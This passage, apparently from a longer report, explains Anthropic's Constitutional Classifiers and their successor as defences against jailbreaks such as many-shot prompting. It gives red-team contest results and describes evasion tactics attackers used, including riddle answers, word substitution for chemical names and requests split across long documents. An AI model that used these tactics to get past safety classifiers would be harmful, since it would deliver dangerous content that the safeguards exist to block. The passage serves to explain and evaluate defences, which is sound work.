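All of these methods are meant to stop the model from producing a harmful answer. A classifier can instead block the answer after the model has produced it but before it reaches the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic with one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

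Both classifiers are language models fine-tuned for this one job. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates many of these, rephrases them or recasts them as known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

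The output classifier updates its score with every token of the answer, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. The user can therefore read a harmless answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end.

This classifier is a separate model that never receives the prompt, so the number of examples in the prompt has no direct effect on its score. Five hundred invented exchanges may make the main model much more likely than five would to explain how to produce a poison, but the explanation itself looks the same in either case. Sharma and colleagues name many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates.

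To test an early version, the team invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants did extract some harmful information.

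That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later one, trained on chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on Anthropic's chat service by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The test combined many kinds of attack, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how well this version blocks many-shot prompts. The strongest evidence from human attackers and the low rate of false refusals came from different versions.

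The system covers only the subjects in its constitution. Most of the harmful requests in the 2024 study were about deception, discrimination, hateful content or regulated goods, and a classifier for chemical weapons would let those answers through. Developers could write a broader constitution, but distinguishing a deceptive email from a persuasive one is much harder than recognising text about a nerve agent, so false refusals would probably increase.

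### Cheaper classifiers with fewer false alarms

The output classifier doesn't see the prompt, and some attackers exploited this. They told the main model to answer in riddles or to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the answer looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the request. Others split a harmful request into pieces, hid them in a long document such as a computer program, and asked the model to put them back together.

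In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. Human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system, and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. That is about half as many per attempt, though a rate based on only two weaknesses is uncertain. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

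The team then reduced the compute needed in two steps. First, a small classifier checked every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. Second, the team added linear probes, simple formulas that estimate harmfulness from the main model's internal activity. The main model produces this activity anyway, so the probes add almost no compute.

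The finished system used more than 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier used about one and a half times as much compute as the team's version of the older system, so the finished system used about 27 times less than that version. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 50 in every 100,000 requests, while the 2025 system had added about 380 refusals per 100,000.

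In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, no one found a method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The intermediate version, which had no probes, was less secure. Experts outside the official contest found universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Attackers who get past such classifiers may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that hide both the request and the reply, using difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions correctly, but only 49% with one method and 32% with the other.

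The new design weakens the argument that prompt length doesn't matter, because the classifier now processes the prompt too. Hundreds of harmful exchanges could make an attack easier to recognise. They could also affect the classifier's output, since it is a language model that can pick up patterns from its input. The published results don't separate many-shot prompts from other attacks, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

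Classifiers and added text protect only models that a company runs on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave them out, including Meta's safety filter, Llama Guard, which is a separate program. Fine-tuning stays with a downloaded model, so Ackerman and Panickssery recommend it for open models, but they acknowledge that further training can remove its protection.
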